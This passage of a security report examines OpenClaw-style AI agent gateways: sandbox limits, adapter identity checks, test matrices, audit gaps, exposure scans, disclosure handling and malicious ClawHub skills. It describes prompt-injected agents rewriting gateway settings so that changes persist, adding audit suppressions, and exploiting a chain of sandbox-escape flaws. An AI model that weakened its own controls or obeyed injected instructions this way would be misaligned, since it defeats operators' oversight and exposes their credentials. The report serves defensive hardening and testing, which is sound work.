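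Some features run outside the sandbox or only resemble one. The `tools.elevated` setting lets chosen senders run commands outside the sandbox, so its list of senders should be very short. Code Mode, which is optional, lets the model call its tools by writing small programs. It uses a part of Node.js that OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes as "not security isolation". Operators can choose a more restricted alternative, QuickJS.

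The command `openclaw sandbox explain` shows where the agent's commands will run. If a command specifically requests a sandbox and none is available, OpenClaw refuses to run it, which is safer than running it on the host.

### When a list of forbidden settings falls behind

A sandbox offers little protection if the agent can turn it off. OpenClaw used to give agents in the owner's sessions a tool that could change the gateway's settings. The developers kept a list of sensitive settings that the tool could not change, but they did not always add new settings to it.

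GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) describes a flaw that let a manipulated model weaken the operator's policies and change how the gateway ran commands, handled network connections and forwarded credentials. The changes remained after a restart, so one successful prompt injection could leave the gateway exposed indefinitely. Only the owner could use the configuration tool, but the maintainers still rated the flaw high severity because they don't treat the model as trusted.

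Version 2026.4.23 reversed the rule, so the tool could change only a short list of settings, such as those for prompts and models.

Suppose a gateway has 200 settings, and a list forbids the agent from changing the 40 dangerous ones. Developers then add 60 more settings, including 12 dangerous ones, but forbid only nine of those. The agent can now change three dangerous settings, and nothing visibly fails. If the gateway instead had a list of ten settings the agent may change, the agent could change none of the new ones. The owner may find that the agent can't change a harmless new setting, but this mistake is easy to notice and fix.

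OpenClaw has since removed the tool's ability to write settings. An agent now requests changes through a separate setup helper, which can perform only defined operations. A person must approve changes requested in a restricted session, but permitted changes need no approval in a session with full access, even if that access came only from the configured default. For agents that read untrusted content, OpenClaw recommends blocking the `gateway` tool, scheduled jobs, and the tools that start or message other sessions.

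The operator can also use the `tools.gatewayPolicy` setting to list every tool and action the model may use. OpenClaw rejects wildcards in this list, and an empty list permits nothing. OpenClaw checks the list after any plugin changes to the request, so a plugin can't bypass the list by changing a permitted action into a forbidden one.

A list of forbidden items can still be useful as a second check. OpenClaw has a list of folders that operators are forbidden to connect to a sandbox. The documented list includes .ssh and .aws, which often contain credentials, but omits .kube, where the Kubernetes command-line program keeps its credentials by default. A separate rule that allows only folders in approved locations should still block .kube, unless the operator turns the rule off.

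### How the Claw Chain flaws worked together

Four flaws patched in April 2026 show what can happen when several separations fail at once. They affected OpenShell, an optional sandbox system for OpenClaw, and the local connection through which programs call OpenClaw's tools. The data-security company Cyera found the flaws and published the details on May 15 in *Claw Chain* (2026).

| Flaw | Severity | What went wrong | What an attacker gained |
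|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44113 | 7.7 | OpenClaw checked a file's location, but the file could change before OpenClaw read it | Files outside the sandbox |
| CVE-2026-44115 | 8.8 | The shell expanded part of a command that had looked safe when OpenClaw checked it | Keys and tokens in environment variables |
| CVE-2026-44118 | 7.8 | OpenClaw accepted a program's own statement that it was acting for the owner | Control of settings and scheduled jobs |
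| CVE-2026-44112 | 9.6 | A file's location could change between the check and a write | The ability to alter files on the host |

An attacker first needed to run code inside the sandbox, for example through prompt injection or a malicious plugin. From there, they could steal credentials, gain the owner's powers and change files on the host to keep their access. Cyera reports that an attacker could use three of the flaws in parallel from the same starting point, so fixing one would not have blocked attacks through the others.

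Better separation would have made some of the flaws less useful to attackers. Reading environment variables reveals no keys if the operator stores them elsewhere. A program can't make itself an owner if the gateway takes owner status from the authenticated session. For the two file flaws, the sandbox should open the file, check where the opened file is located, and read or write using the same file handle.

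Cyera cites two search engines for internet-connected devices, which found about 65,000 and about 180,000 public OpenClaw servers. The counts may overlap, and they don't show how many servers were vulnerable, because they include servers that didn't use OpenShell or had already installed the fixes. Cyera sells products for protecting data used by AI agents, and its report describes no actual attack.

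Sandboxing still helps despite the chain. Without a sandbox, a hijacked agent that can run commands on the host can read or change files there without exploiting the two file flaws.

Version 2026.4.22 contained all four repairs, according to The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors*. Version 2026.4.23 or later therefore also includes the repair to the settings tool. Cyera advises operators to replace any credential that OpenClaw could reach, because updating doesn't stop someone from using a key they have already stolen.

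### One compromised Discord adapter under two designs

Suppose a company's gateway connects to Discord, Slack, Telegram and WhatsApp, with one credential for each. It also holds a model provider's key, a mailbox password, a GitHub token and the password for its control plane, which makes eight credentials. It stores 45 conversations: 12 from Discord, 20 from Slack, five from Telegram and eight from WhatsApp. An attacker finds a flaw that lets them run code in the Discord adapter.

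In the first design, all the adapters run inside the gateway process. In the second, the Discord adapter runs in its own container and sends its messages to a separate agent. That agent has no shell and no access to the mailbox or GitHub. It can see only its current session and reply only to the conversation it is answering. The operator has also turned off access between agents, so the other agents can't read hostile text from the Discord sessions.

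| What the attacker can reach | Shared gateway process | Separate container and restricted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | 8 of 8 | 2 of 9 |
| Conversations | 45 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Bots they can send messages as | 4 | 1 |
| Gateway settings | Yes | No |

The second design has a ninth credential because the adapter needs a key to connect to the gateway. The attacker gets that key and the Discord token. They can read messages in the 12 Discord conversations as these pass through the adapter, and can use the token to request earlier ones from Discord.

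The container alone would not produce these results. If the Discord agent kept OpenClaw's default access to sessions, the attacker could forge a message from the owner and ask it to search the other 33 conversations. If the agent also had a shell on the gateway's machine, the attacker could ask it to open the files containing the other credentials.

An OpenClaw operator can get close to the second design by running a separate gateway for Discord in a Fleet container. That gateway would hold only the Discord token, its own control-plane password and a key for the model provider. After an attack, the company would have to replace those three credentials rather than all eight, and warn the people in 12 conversations rather than 45.

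## Testing adapters before release and in a running installation

A broken security check is easy to miss because the gateway keeps working. An adapter that skips a signature check still answers genuine messages, and a container connected to the wrong folder still runs commands. To find these mistakes, developers and operators have to send messages that the gateway should refuse and check that it refuses them.

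### A shared interface for adapters

Suwansathit and colleagues propose a security interface, a list of functions that every new OpenClaw adapter would have to provide. It would cover the sender's stable identifier, proof of an event's origin, and limits on where the adapter may send credentials. They call the recommendation "organizational rather than technical", since the repairs they studied needed no new cryptography.

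They name two functions, `verifyPlatformWebhook` and `resolveAllowlistIdentity`. A fuller version might look like this:

```
verify(request, settings)    -> a verified event, or a refusal
identify(verified event)     -> platform, scope, stable ID
credentialHosts              -> servers that may receive the token
```

Because `identify` accepts only a verified event, a developer who forgets to verify a request gets a compile error. But the compiler can't check whether `verify` works correctly, so a version that approves every request would still compile.

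| Requirement | What the common code can enforce | What each platform's adapter must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identity | Compare only the platform, scope and ID, and refuse the message if one is missing | The field that holds the ID, and where that ID is unique |
| Origin | Keep the raw body, limit its size, detect repeats, and refuse anything unverified | The signature formula, the headers and the type of key |
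| Credential limits | Send the token only to listed servers, check redirects, and remove the token from logs | The servers that the platform uses for messages and files |

The last requirement matters because an adapter often needs its token to download an attachment. If it sends the token to whatever address the event contains, an attacker can supply a link to their own server and collect the token. Tokens can also leak through logs. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw had written Telegram bot tokens to its debugging log.

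The common code can't always detect when an adapter has supplied the wrong field. It could reject a Telegram ID that contains letters, but on Nextcloud "alice" could be either an ID or a display name. Only a test that changes the display name but keeps the ID the same will show which one the adapter uses.

### Building the test matrix

The requirements in the earlier sections can be reduced to eight properties, each with a test that every adapter has to pass.

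| Property | Test | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Change one byte of a signed request | The gateway refuses it |
| Freshness | Send the same signed request twice | The agent runs once |
| Stable identity | Give a stranger's account the owner's display name | The gateway refuses the stranger |
| Scope | Write from an account with the same name on another server | The gateway refuses it |
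| Event permissions | Press an approval button from an account that may not approve | The command stays on hold |
| Revocation | Remove a sender while the agent is working on their task | The gateway blocks the next tool call |
| Separate conversations | Have two people write to an agent that should keep their histories apart | Neither person's text appears in the other's history |
| Credential limits | Send an attachment link that leads to an unlisted server | The server doesn't receive the token |

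Fifteen adapters and eight properties give 120 cells, and the developers mark each one "passed", "failed" or "not applicable". They can write eight tests instead of 120, one for each property, and have each adapter supply sample events in its platform's format.

A cell marked "not applicable" should include the reason, because the reason may stop being true. For example, the signature test doesn't apply to a Telegram adapter that polls, but developers need to test Telegram's secret as soon as somebody turns on webhooks. An empty cell means nobody has run the test, so developers should treat it as a failure.

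OpenClaw's public advisories fill in part of such a matrix. In the extract below, "failed" means that a 2026 advisory describes a failure, and "unknown" means that the advisories discussed in this report aren't enough to determine the result.

| Property | Telegram | Slack | Discord | Matrix | Nextcloud Talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Failed | Unknown | Not applicable over a socket | Unknown | Unknown |
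| Stable identity | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Scope | Not applicable | Unknown | Not applicable | Failed | Unknown |
| Event permissions | Unknown | Failed | Failed | Unknown | Unknown |

The stable identity row shows that the problem affected the whole project. The Telegram column alone would suggest only a faulty adapter.

The share of cells that pass is a poor measure of safety. If 98 of 100 applicable cells pass, either of the two failures might still let a stranger use the agent. It would be safer to hold back any adapter with a failed cell and release the others.

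### Messages the gateway must refuse

Each refusal test needs a matching message that the gateway must accept. Otherwise an adapter that refuses everything would pass. The two messages should differ only in the property being tested. If a developer tests a renamed account but also gets the signature wrong, the adapter will refuse the message even if it would have accepted the name.

The tests also need to check more than whether the gateway replies. In several of the Slack flaws, an unapproved person's reaction or button press added text to a session without producing a reply. A test should therefore confirm that the gateway didn't call the model, run a tool or save the text.

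To test how the gateway handles renamed accounts, the developer puts one account's ID on the allowlist and gives its display name to a second account. The gateway must refuse the second account and still accept the first after its owner chooses a new name. The developer should then put the name itself on the list, restart the gateway and try again, because looking up names at startup probably caused several of the flaws found in June.

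**The same name on another server.** If the allowlist contains @alice:trusted.example, the gateway must refuse @alice:evil.example. For Slack, the equivalent test uses two workspaces.

To test how an adapter handles a bad signature, the developer should change the body, remove the signature, remove the key from the gateway's settings, and send the request through a proxy on the same machine. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a common test suite would have caught the Telnyx, Telegram and Twilio flaws before release, but this is true only if the suite covers the unusual settings in which those flaws appeared. An adapter with four on-or-off settings that affect verification has 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and a computer can easily test them all.

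To test replay protection, the developer sends an exact copy of an earlier request, then a copy whose signature is encoded differently, as in the Telnyx flaw. The agent must run only for the original request.

An approved sender asks for a command that needs confirmation, and the gateway posts a button in a group. If another group member without permission to approve the command presses the button, the command must stay on hold until someone with that permission responds.

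To test revocation, the developer starts a task that makes several tool calls and removes the sender after the first call. A new message from the removed account would only test whether new requests are blocked, and the Trail of Bits review showed that revoking access must also stop tasks already in progress.

### When a passing test protects a flaw

A test checks whether code does what the test's author expected, so it can't reveal that the expectation was wrong. OpenClaw's old tests for Telegram and Nextcloud Talk passed because they checked that name matching worked. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the Nextcloud flaw lasted through several releases.

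Such a test can even make the flaw harder to remove. A developer who deleted the username check would have seen the test fail and might have thought the deletion was a mistake.

One remedy is to write the rule before the test and base it on what an attacker can do. For example, the rule "An account that shares only a name with an allowed sender must be refused" would have contradicted the old Telegram test. Someone other than the adapter's author should check the rule against the platform's documentation, since the author may have misread it.

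Developers can also check the test suite itself by temporarily deleting the signature check. If every test still passes, the suite doesn't cover that check. They should take some sample events from real test accounts, because events written by hand may reflect the same misunderstanding of the platform as the adapter.

### Searching every adapter after one flaw

When a developer confirms a flaw in one adapter, they should check all the others for the same mistake. Of OpenClaw's 15 adapters, 12 had an advisory for trusting a changeable name. When the first of these flaws was discovered, 11 of the other 14 adapters still had a similar one.

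Searching for identical code would miss many of these cases because the adapters use different names for their fields and functions. A developer does better to restate the flaw as a general question, such as "Can anything the sender controls decide whether the gateway admits them?", and then trace every value that reaches the allowlist, including values the gateway looks up at startup or copies from the settings. The February repair to Matrix fixed the comparison of incoming messages but kept a name lookup, and asking this question would have drawn attention to that lookup.

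The developer then adds a test for the flaw to the shared suite and runs it on every adapter. This protects future adapters too, if the project requires them to pass the suite before release.

### Checking a running gateway

Operators usually can't review the adapters' code, but they can check which adapters are running and how they behave. The following steps take perhaps an hour on a small installation.

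1. **List the enabled adapters.** The list should include every bot account, plugin and public webhook address, along with the people who use each one.
2. **Remove the ones nobody uses.** The operator should uninstall the plugin and also revoke the bot's token on the platform, because a copied token keeps working after the adapter has gone.
3. **Check which parts of the gateway the internet can reach.** The control plane should not respond to a phone on mobile data. If the gateway uses webhooks, the proxy should pass on only those addresses.
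4. **Run the built-in audit.** The operator should deal with open access and missing passwords before the less serious findings.
5. **Send messages from a second account.** The account should not be on any allowlist.
6. **Update, then repeat the checks.** An update can change what the agent may do, as version 2026.9.2 did when it gave agents broader access to one another's sessions.

Network exposure depends partly on how the operator installed OpenClaw. According to OpenClaw, an ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same machine, while its container images accept them from other machines by default and need authentication. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the security company SecurityScorecard claims OpenClaw listens on every network interface "out of the box". That fits the container images but not the ordinary installation.

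For the messages in step 5, the operator can include an unusual word, such as "heron-42", and search the transcripts for it afterwards. From the second account, the operator should send a direct message, mention the bot in a group, edit that message, react to one of the bot's replies and press any visible buttons. The operator should then change the account's display name to match the owner's and repeat these actions. With OpenClaw's default settings, the direct message should produce a pairing notice, and the word should not appear in any session.

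The operator can then approve the second account, confirm that it can do only what was intended, remove it and send another message from it. The last message also shows whether the operator has found both places where OpenClaw stores approved senders. These messages can't test whether a webhook accepts forgeries, because the platform delivers and signs them like any others. The operator has to rely on the developers' tests for that.

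### What OpenClaw's audit can and cannot find

The command `openclaw security audit` reads the gateway's settings and file permissions and reports anything that looks unsafe. According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, the ordinary audit changes nothing and doesn't load installed plugins. With `--deep`, the audit also contacts the running gateway, runs any checks that plugins provide, and scans the code of plugins and skills for suspicious patterns.

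OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists the most common findings and their severity. The table compares some of these with problems described in earlier sections.

| Problem | Does the audit find it? |
|---|---|
| Anyone can send the bot direct messages | Yes, as critical |
| Other machines can reach a gateway that has no password or token | Yes, as critical |
| Strangers in open groups can reach an agent with file or command tools | Yes, as a warning or critical |
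| Several people's direct messages share one history | Yes, as a warning |
| The allowlist contains names | Yes, on several platforms |
| The allowlist contains the wrong person's ID | No |
| An adapter's code skips a signature check | No |
| The installed version of OpenClaw has a known flaw | The list includes no such check |
| A plugin contains malicious code | Only if `--deep` recognizes a suspicious pattern |

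The audit examines an installation's settings, so it can miss a flaw that affects every copy of the program. The independent guide *security audit command reference* states that the audit "does not scan source code for vulnerabilities". An operator running the version with the Telnyx flaw could therefore have seen a clean report. The audit warns about outdated versions of Node.js, the program that runs OpenClaw, but it checks only the copy of Node.js running the audit, and the gateway may use a different one.

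The audit's severity ratings don't always match the risk. If the operator has turned on `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`, a changeable name can let somebody in, but the audit marks its specific finding for this setting only as information. When the setting is off, names can't admit anyone, yet they produce a warning. The audit also has a general warning for settings that begin with "dangerous" or "dangerously", so an operator who reads all the warnings should still notice the problem.

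Even the deep scan checks at most 500 source files per plugin or skill and skips files larger than 1 MiB. If a plugin has more than 500 source files, the audit warns that the scan was incomplete. Malicious code that doesn't match a known pattern can also get through, so a clean scan is not a reason to trust an unknown author.

With `--fix`, the audit restricts access to sensitive files and switches open groups to an allowlist. For WhatsApp, it may fill the new group allowlist with people the operator had approved for direct messages, so the operator should check that they all belong there. `--fix` doesn't replace passwords, turn off tools, change the gateway's network exposure or remove plugins.

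Some findings reflect a deliberate choice. The software company's public Discord server, for instance, will trigger a warning that its members face no further restrictions. The owner can suppress that finding and record a reason, and other findings will still appear. An agent that can run shell commands might also add a suppression, because OpenClaw applies only its usual command approvals to that change. The report always includes a notice when suppressions are in force, and any the owner doesn't recognize are worth investigating.

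### What internet scans have counted

Reports on internet scans for OpenClaw gateways should distinguish three conditions. A gateway is reachable if it responds to a connection from the internet, unauthenticated if it lets strangers in without a password or token, and vulnerable if it has a flaw that an attacker can use under its current settings. Several companies run these scans, and news reports often describe the results as vulnerable systems.

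Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that a search of the public internet on January 31, 2026, found 21,639 OpenClaw instances. Most required a token before a visitor could do anything. The search matched control pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed gateways that had already changed to the OpenClaw name.

The security company Bitsight scanned OpenClaw's default port every day from January 27 to February 8. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports more than 30,000 distinct instances over that period. This is a cumulative total, not the number online on any one day. The scans miss gateways that operators have moved to another port or placed behind a proxy.

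Cruz describes two common ways operators exposed their gateways. Some put a proxy on the same machine, which could remove authentication completely because the gateway treated every visitor as a local user. Others turned on a setting that skipped device pairing. Those gateways still required a password or token, but OpenClaw accepted one as short as "a". The current audit warns about any shared password under 24 characters.

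SecurityScorecard looked for the project's icons and for names in certificates, according to *securityscorecard strike report*, a set of third-party notes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the search found 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses, or about 1.4 per address.

By March, the published counts were much further apart. *ASTELD* cites checks that found about 500,000 instances, while *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) gives a Censys count of 63,070 for March 31. The most recent figure, from July, is in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026).

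| Date in 2026 | What the scan counted | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 to February 8 | Distinct instances on the default port | More than 30,000 | Cruz |
| January 31 | Control pages with one of two titles | 21,639 | Censys |
| Published by February 9 | Instances matched by icon, certificate or domain name | 40,214 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Late March | "Internet-facing" instances | About 500,000 | *ASTELD* |
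| March 31 | Instances that responded to a probe that day | 63,070 | CyberDesserts |
| July | Exposed control panels | More than 54,000 | Sabin |

The two March figures differ by a factor of eight, which is too large a change for a few days, so the scans must have counted different things. The Censys figure is more useful because all the instances responded on a known date. CyberDesserts writes that exposure had fallen sharply since February. Censys's own figures rose between January and March and then fell somewhat by July, although its methods may have changed between scans.

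Estimates of how many gateways were vulnerable are even less reliable. SiliconANGLE reports that SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 instances as open to remote code execution and classified 63% of deployments as exploitable. But 12,812 is 32% of 40,214. It would be 63% of about 20,300, so the percentage may come from an earlier stage of the scan or a different definition. *ASTELD* gives more than 15,000 directly exploitable instances out of roughly 500,000, or 3%.

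SecurityScorecard also linked 549 instances to earlier breaches. The same address or organization may have had a breach before OpenClaw was installed, so this doesn't show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw.

These doubts are little comfort to an operator. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's default port and received the first probes within minutes. Some attackers ignored the AI model and tried to bypass the gateway's authentication. A strong password would stop many of these attempts, but keeping the control plane off the public internet also protects it from flaws nobody has found yet.

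### How quickly operators update

There is little direct evidence on how long OpenClaw operators take to install updates. The closest is the SecurityScorecard scan. HEAL Security reports that fixes for several serious flaws came out on January 29, but 78% of the exposed instances still had the Clawdbot or Moltbot name when SecurityScorecard published its results about 11 days later.

The name on a control page is only a rough guide to the software's version. Clawdbot and Moltbot are earlier names for OpenClaw, although *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) treats them as separate offshoots, so either name suggests an old release. It doesn't show that the operator was slow to update. Bitsight saw the number of Moltbot instances rise after the project had become OpenClaw, which suggests that some people were installing an outdated version for the first time. A page with the OpenClaw name could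 also be several releases behind.

Data on n8n, a program that connects AI models to other services and stores the credentials for them, give some idea of what to expect. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026) reports Censys's finding that the median exposed server was 103 releases behind, or about four months. Censys also found that 76% of the servers whose version it could read ran a release with at least one critical flaw.

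If OpenClaw operators were equally slow, a gateway in mid-July would have been four months behind, running a March release without any of the five display-name fixes made in May. All five flaws were on public record by mid-July, so an attacker would have known what to look for. But OpenClaw has different users and a different update process, so the real delay could be shorter or longer.

News of a serious flaw can speed up updates. Before October 2024, a median of 1.9% of servers running Cleo's file-transfer software upgraded each month. The rate rose to 38.4% after the disclosure of a critical flaw, and 63% had upgraded by January, after reports of attacks. But in a study of four products, including Cleo, use of the oldest versions barely declined over two and a half years.

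Checking for new releases weekly is safer than waiting for news of attacks, which is especially risky for a gateway because its operator may be among the first victims. The operator should compare the installed version with the latest one, update any separately installed plugins, restart the gateway, and confirm that the new version is running. Then they should run the audit and send the second account's messages again.

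## Handling vulnerability reports and governing the project

An operator can install a fix only after somebody at the project has read the report, confirmed the flaw and published a new version. If the flaw is in an adapter, that person also needs to know the platform and have a test account on it. A project with dozens of adapters should therefore decide in advance who accepts new adapters, who maintains each one, who can publish releases, who reads private reports, and when to remove an unmaintained adapter.

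### Who looks after an adapter

OpenClaw assigns maintainers to parts of the program. A copy of its contributor guide lists maintainers for Telegram, Discord, IRC, BlueBubbles and other parts. It lists Steinberger as "Benevolent Dictator", a traditional open-source title for a founder who has the final word. According to its onboarding notes, new maintainers should choose a part from an ownership table and watch a release. Other developers can publish an adapter as a separate plugin, which they maintain themselves.

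Hermes Agent steers outside developers toward plugins. A built-in adapter requires changes to 20 or more files, while a plugin requires none in the core, according to Nous Research's *Adding a Platform Adapter*. The project also doesn't accept plugins that connect Hermes to third-party products, such as analytics services. Nous Research's *Contributing to Hermes Agent* attributes this policy to "maintenance load, not quality", since the team would have to keep each plugin working with a service it doesn't control.

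NanoClaw keeps all its platform-specific adapters on a branch separate from main, and operators copy in the ones they want. A developer who offers a new adapter has to include a test and a REMOVE.md file, which reverses every change the installation made. NanoClaw's maintainers then add the code to the adapter branch themselves.

These arrangements make it fairly clear who starts looking after an adapter, but not what happens when that person leaves. The security policies of OpenClaw and Hermes Agent set no deadline for removing an adapter that has lost its maintainer. A reasonable rule would be to stop offering the adapter to new users if nobody has taken it over after 60 days, or immediately if it has a serious flaw that nobody can fix.

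Deleting the adapter's code from the project's repository leaves existing copies on operators' machines, so the project should also publish an advisory stating that no fixed version exists and have its audit command warn operators who still use the adapter. NanoClaw's removal file would help because an operator could follow it without understanding the code.

### Reporting a flaw privately

Describing a flaw in a public forum alerts attackers before operators have a fix. OpenClaw and Nous Research accept private reports by email or through GitHub. The table compares a copy of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* with Nous Research's policy for Hermes.

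| Question | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|
| What must a report show? | A reproduction, demonstrated impact and advice on a repair | A reproduction and the trust boundary the flaw crosses |
| Does prompt injection count by itself? | No | No |
| Does a malicious third-party plugin count? | No, because installed plugins are trusted code | No, unless Hermes hid what the operator was installing |
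| When can the reporter publish? | No fixed date | After 90 days or when a fix is out, whichever comes first |
| Is there a reward? | No | No |

OpenClaw assigns each incident an owner. According to OpenClaw's *Incident response*, the team acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw, and writes a fix with a test to catch the flaw if it returns. The team prepares a release "as fast as practical" for critical and high-severity flaws, and includes other fixes in the normal release. Afterwards, it reviews why it hadn't detected the flaw earlier.

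A fixed disclosure deadline, such as Nous Research's 90 days, means operators eventually learn of a vulnerability even if the project never acts. It doesn't guarantee that the project will reply to the report, as the unanswered reports about Hermes Agent show.

NanoClaw has had the same problem. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-17433* describes an authorization flaw in the code that handles approvals. The reporter told the project early through an issue report, but it had not responded by the time the record appeared, when a working exploit was already public. The attack requires local access, which limits the danger. At least two people should read a project's vulnerability reports, so that someone still sees a serious one when the other is away.

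### What happened to OpenClaw's 1,309 reports

Between January 10 and April 30, 2026, OpenClaw's repository accumulated 1,309 advisories, including private reports. OpenClaw published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, leaving 28 in neither group.

| Severity label | Total | Published | Closed as invalid | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 | 95 | 0 |
| Any other | 1,200 | 521 | 651 | 28 |
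| All | 1,309 | 535 | 746 | 28 |

The maintainers rejected 87% of the reports labelled critical, compared with 54% of the others. Steinberger blames reporters who want credit for an alarming discovery, and gives examples such as "plugins execute code", which is what plugins are meant to do. The figures fit his explanation, but they are based on the maintainers' own decisions, and nobody independent has checked how many of the 95 rejected critical reports needed a fix.

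The total averages about 12 reports a day. If each took half an hour to assess (an illustrative figure), assessment alone would take six hours a day, including weekends. OpenClaw has since published advisories more slowly. It counted 647 in total on August 27, so it had published fewer than one a day, on average, since the end of April.

A written trust model makes triage, the sorting of reports by urgency, much faster because the maintainer can check whether the reported behavior crosses a boundary. Suppose one report states that the agent can run shell commands, and another that a Slack user who isn't on the allowlist can add text to a session. If the owner gave the agent a shell, the first behavior crosses no boundary, and the maintainer can close the report with a link to the trust model. The second behavior bypasses the sender check, so it needs investigation. Without a written trust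 model, the maintainer might have to argue about the first report for days.

A project's security documentation can prevent bad reports. Trail of Bits had engineers use AI models to search many open-source projects for flaws, and found that the models rated everything as critical unless they had explicit guidance. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* describes the security documentation of PyCA, a group that maintains cryptography software for Python, as "dramatically effective" at reducing false alarms, but gives no figures for the improvement.

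OpenClaw handles a vulnerability report fastest when the report identifies the exact file, function and lines at fault, and it gives low priority to a report without advice on a repair. A security researcher can supply these details, but an operator who has just watched a stranger use their bot may not be able to. Steinberger writes that he would rather read a "slightly broken report with a real reproduction" than a polished one without substance. The policy would serve operators better if it required from them only the version, the settings and a description of what happened.

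### Can a trust model hide an unsafe default?

The people who write a project's trust model also decide which vulnerability reports it excludes. They could leave a dangerous setting on, call it intentional, and close every report about it.

A dispute over Hermes Agent's Skills Guard, which scans skills for suspicious patterns before installation, shows both sides of this objection. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2509* (2026) describes an injection flaw in the component that handles multi-word prompts, and rates it 7.3 out of 10 (high) on one version of the standard severity scale and 5.5 on a newer one. Under the Hermes policy, getting past Skills Guard's patterns isn't a vulnerability, because the project treats the scanner as an aid to the operator's own review.

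Nous Research's rule is reasonable because attackers can always reword a malicious instruction. If every phrase the scanner missed counted as a vulnerability, the project would publish advisories indefinitely without making the scanner dependable. The high rating also assumes that the attack requires no user action, but someone normally has to install a skill before it can do harm.

But a person who sees a feature called Skills Guard may reasonably expect it to protect them. In its policy, Nous Research expects operators to read a skill's Python code themselves, which many can't do. It accepts reports of scanner misses as ordinary bugs but doesn't include them in its advisories, so operators who follow only the advisories won't learn about them. Treating these misses as ordinary bugs is defensible, but the product should warn people at installation that a clean scan doesn't make a skill safe.

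The objection is stronger for defaults. Hermes runs commands directly on the host by default, but its policy doesn't support this if the agent also reads email. Somebody who installs Hermes and connects a mailbox can therefore end up with an unsupported setup without changing any security setting.

After version 2026.9.2 widened agents' default access to each other's sessions, OpenClaw added complaints about that access to the list of findings it closes without action. It also describes running host commands without approval as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself".

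Under the trust model, some flaws that begin with a manipulated model still count as vulnerabilities. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) described a flaw in which an address chosen by the model could cause OpenClaw to send the gateway's credentials to another program on the same machine. The maintainers published an advisory because the credentials had gone somewhere they shouldn't. Hermes's policy also treats it as a vulnerability if an adapter lets people in because the operator hasn't set an allowlist.

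The objection is partly right. A trust model is a fair way to decide whether code broke a security promise, but it can't show that the promise was good enough. A project could review whether its promises are good enough separately, by keeping a public list of disputed defaults with the reason for each and the date of the next review. Maintainers could still close the report quickly, and users would have a place to argue for a safer setting.

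### AI systems that find flaws and people who repair them

AI systems have made flaws much easier to find. AISLE's system was the largest source of OpenClaw's early advisories, and ten of its 15 findings were of high or critical severity. AISLE, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, lists the GitHub user vincentkoc as the next largest source, with nine findings. Vincent Koc is now the OpenClaw Foundation's chief architect.

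One of AISLE's less serious findings was a command injection flaw in the maintainers' tools. Such a flaw can let an attacker run commands on a maintainer's computer, which may hold the credentials for changing the project. Maintainers should therefore test their internal scripts as carefully as they test the gateway.

The same technology also produces reports that look convincing but are wrong. In January 2026, the file-transfer project curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports after receiving too many that referred to real functions but described nothing an attacker could use.

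Patch the Planet, the program behind the Trail of Bits audit of OpenClaw, tries to check findings before reporting them. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers first agree with a project's maintainers on what help it needs. AI models then search for flaws, and an engineer reproduces each finding, removes duplicates and corrects the severity before a maintainer sees it. The engineers also write fixes and tests, and the maintainers decide what to accept.

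In the program's first week, Trail of Bits opened 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 51 public issues across 19 projects. Maintainers had accepted 37 of the pull requests by the time Trail of Bits published the results. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, fixed eight privately reported flaws within hours. These are early figures from the organizations running the program, and OpenClaw was not among the initial projects they named. Still, they show that reporters can do most of the work before maintainers receive a report.

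The program has also automated the search for old vulnerabilities that recur in other code. Separate AI agents reject duplicates and weak findings, and an engineer confirms the rest. A gateway project could run this kind of search on all its adapters after each fix.

Trail of Bits concludes that finding flaws is now easier than confirming them, judging their severity and writing a fix the maintainers will accept. OpenClaw's maintainers do this work on a project that changes very quickly. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports more than 80,000 commits by August 26. That is about 290 a day since the first release, far too many for a small group to read closely.

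The project scans new code automatically and uses a bot called ClawSweeper to sort issues and proposed changes. Most of the maintainers have other jobs. Automation can save them time, but a bot that reads strangers' bug reports is exposed to prompt injection, so it shouldn't be able to approve code, publish a release or open private reports.

### The yahoofinance skill and vetting on ClawHub

Maintainers can review the code in their own repository, but operators also install skills and plugins from registries where anyone can publish, such as OpenClaw's ClawHub. OpenSourceMalware's list of malicious skills includes "yahoofinance", a ClawHub skill whose name suggests a simple tool for looking up share prices. OpenSourceMalware identifies the publisher as jordanprater, an account that also published skills with names such as "youtube-summarize" and "twittertrends".

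The Hacker News (2026) reports that Koi Security examined 2,857 ClawHub skills and found that 341 of them, or 12%, were malicious. Of these, 335 told users to install a supposed prerequisite that was really Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. OpenSourceMalware's entry for "twittertrends" lists a download called openclawcli.zip, which sounds like an official OpenClaw tool.

This method can defeat a scanner that examines only the skill's own files, because those files may contain only ordinary instructions and a link to the harmful program on another server. A reviewer can still ask why a tool that looks up share prices would need a separate program from an unknown website.

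In February 2026, ClawHub began automatically scanning skills with VirusTotal, which checks files against many malware detectors. At first, OpenClaw automatically approved skills with a "benign" result, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones.

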